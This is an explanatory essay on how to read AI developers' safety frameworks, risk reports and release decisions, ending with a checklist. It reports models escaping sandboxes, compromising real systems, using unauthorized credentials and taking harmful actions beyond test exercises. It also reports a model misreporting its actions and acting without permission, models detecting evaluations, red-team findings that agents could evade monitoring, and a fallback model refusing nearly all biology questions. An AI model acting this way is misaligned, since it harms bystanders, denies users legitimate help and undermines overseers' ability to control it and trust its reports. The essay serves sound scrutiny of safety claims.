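A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A developer can usually still release a model that reaches the threshold. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and released it with tighter safeguards. A reader therefore has to check whether the developer placed the model at the right level and whether the safeguards are strong enough for it.

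Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. In one exercise, expert teams used the model on difficult scientific problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without a model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for the work that teams did with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

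Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that readers can't tell what score would have crossed the threshold. His objection is strong, because a developer that sets the cutoff only after seeing the results can always find a reason why the latest increase was too small. The 15-day figure is also only the graders' estimate, not the result of a trial with and without the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the "High" and "Critical" levels. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal limits for the amount of computing used in training, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

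The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Google describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, and looks for reasoning abilities that could let a model undermine human control.

The three developers treat the main risks as follows:

| Developer | Hallucination | Misuse | Misalignment |
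|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons; separate cyber tests | Overall risk rating, supported by a risk report |
| OpenAI | Reported | "High" and "Critical" levels, including for biology and cybersecurity | Alignment tests that can block internal use or release |
| Google DeepMind | Reported | Critical capability levels | Exploratory levels for undermining human control |

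None of the three frameworks sets a hallucination rate that would block a release. They are meant for severe harm, such as a biological attack, not for errors like a false answer about a tenant's notice period. Customers therefore have to set their own limits. The letting agency could, for example, reject any assistant that misstates more than 1 in 200 of its leases.

### Decisions before release

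A model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

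OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the company's precautions into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. OpenAI has said that the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

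Some of the precautions are specific enough to check. OpenAI trains models without internet access, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, but that figure doesn't include the time it takes to detect a problem.

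For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Outsiders would need the tests, the scores and the cutoff to judge how strict this requirement is.

### How to read a risk report

In a risk report, the developer has to connect its test results to a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects most of its behaviour. Another is that, if such misalignment exists, Anthropic's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

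Because the precautions are only somewhat likely to work, most of the reassurance has to come from the claim that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Suppose, using invented numbers, that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance and that the precautions would fail 40% of the time. The chance that the model is misaligned and the precautions fail is then 0.8%. If the chance of hidden misalignment were really 10%, that combined chance would be 4%.

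Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, each weaker than the conclusion. It says that experience with earlier models and the alignment tests each make hidden misalignment "unlikely", and that experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognizes tests could have misled Anthropic in several of these arguments. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

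OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to write similar structured safety documentation earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that AI models are harder to analyse as rigorously.

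### The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 as low. This is a judgement about the whole situation, including what the model can do, how people use it and how well the company monitors it, not a rate of bad behaviour. Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The best evidence of improvement comes from a test in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

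Mythos 5 broke the rule more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2, a difference far too large to be due to chance even if the test had only 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.2's 0.2-point lead over Opus 5.5 isn't meaningful unless the test was very large, because reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 120,000 scenarios per model. The figures support the claim that Mythos 5.2 breaks this kind of rule much less often than Mythos 5 in the same kind of test. As with any staged test, they don't show how often Mythos 5.2 will break such rules in real tasks.

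In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is a serious problem for testing the model. At that rate, only 40 of 1,000 test cases would be free of suspicion. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, it could still have a violation rate of about 7% when it suspects nothing.

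The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better, and it doesn't apply to Anthropic's sandbox test, which used different scenarios. It would be less worrying if the model had the same suspicion during most of its ordinary work, because the test would then resemble real use in this respect. The institute or Anthropic could check this by measuring how often the suspicion arises on real tasks.

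Anthropic has its own measure of evaluation awareness, which is based on the model's internal activity as well as what it writes. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit scored high on this measure, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, which is a stricter condition than considering the possibility. Cheema criticizes the card for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A paired test with the awareness suppressed would provide an estimate.

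Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was also in dispute. The card includes a summary by METR (2026), which tested an early version of the model in September and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold.

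Mowshowitz disagreed, pointing to a separate METR report that put the speed-up of research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times. The day after the launch, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing, though not in the card, that it had in fact met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

### Three release decisions

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because attackers could use it to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models, but gave the model only to selected organizations that would use it to fix such flaws. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. He argues that the danger was concrete this time, whereas OpenAI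 had held back GPT-2 as a general precaution.

Outsiders could only partly confirm the danger. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit security flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Even so, restricting the model was easy to reverse, unlike releasing it.

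In June, Anthropic released a similar model to everyone as Claude Fable 5. Its safeguards detect requests on certain subjects and send them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that these safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

The 5% is an average over all users, so some users could see a much higher rate. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or cybersecurity and the safeguards caught every one, the average would be 4%, but a biologist would almost never get an answer from Fable. This fits Vals AI's finding that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions in those fields.

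Sending requests to a weaker model limits the harm from a failure, since that model knows less, but it also makes the weaker model part of the product. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests on the later Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Evaluators should therefore test both models and the system that chooses between them. Governments can also overrule a developer's release decision. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that government directives had forced earlier Fable and Mythos models off the market for a time.

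OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is the clearest case of misalignment tests stopping a release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for The Wall Street Journal, describes the model as more capable than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone. But it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

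The decision shows that a finished, commercially valuable model can fail OpenAI's standard. It doesn't show how high the standard is, or how narrowly other models passed. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also a weak test if the predecessor had the same fault.

How a developer classifies an error can affect whether a model is released. For example, a model may report that it ran a check on a program when it never did, and the user may be unable to tell whether the model was confused or deceptive. Counting the false report as a hallucination slightly raises the published hallucination rate, while counting it as deception can contribute to stopping the release.

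### Self-assessment and outside testers

Developers can examine things that outsiders can't. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's later search of about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. No outside organization could have done this quickly, if at all. Developers can also test a model during training, before anyone else has access to it.

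The same episode shows why self-assessment isn't enough. Anthropic's original scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents and missed a fourth, which came to light only because the company was collecting transcripts for METR. *Improving our alignment and security practices* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in earlier system cards but evidently did not have them under control.

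Developers also have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August while they disagreed about whether to slow down. Safety measures can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs. Such costs give a company a reason to interpret borderline results favourably, though OpenAI accepted the cost of monitoring and later gave up a planned launch.

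Another weakness is that developers can change the rules. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework when Astra was close to the "Critical" level. Anthropic's August risk report lists new thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons, along with changes to what the company redacts. A new threshold may well be better than the old one, but a reader can't tell whether a model passed because it was safer or because the threshold had changed. The developer could make this clear by also publishing the result under the old rule.

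It can even be unclear who assesses the models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

Outside testers have found problems that matter to these decisions. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, but any rate in that range is serious. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard, since the test itself can harm bystanders.

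METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways for an agent to avoid detection and reports that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs. Someone reading only OpenAI's documents could not have discovered these gaps.

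But outside testers usually depend on the developer for access. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. METR was not paid for its work on Mythos 5.2, which removes one conflict of interest, but it did that work mainly through the API, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR's later study of research speed at Anthropic drew on much more internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

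Reviewers can do some useful work without access to the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how transparent and verifiable they are. Such a comparison can reveal missing information but not a wrong result. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to test models before release, which would make access depend less on a developer's goodwill.

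### A checklist for safety claims

Before relying on a figure from a system card or a news report about one, a reader should find the answers to these questions:

- Which checkpoint did the testers use? METR's September version of Mythos 5.2 was not necessarily the model that Anthropic released in November.
- Which prompt did the model get, including the system message, the chat template and any tools?
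- What is the denominator? It could be all questions, questions attempted, claims, sessions or scenarios.
- How many trials were there, and how many attempts did each attacker get?
- Were the safeguards on or off?
- Who graded the results, how often was the grader wrong, and could the developer edit the report?
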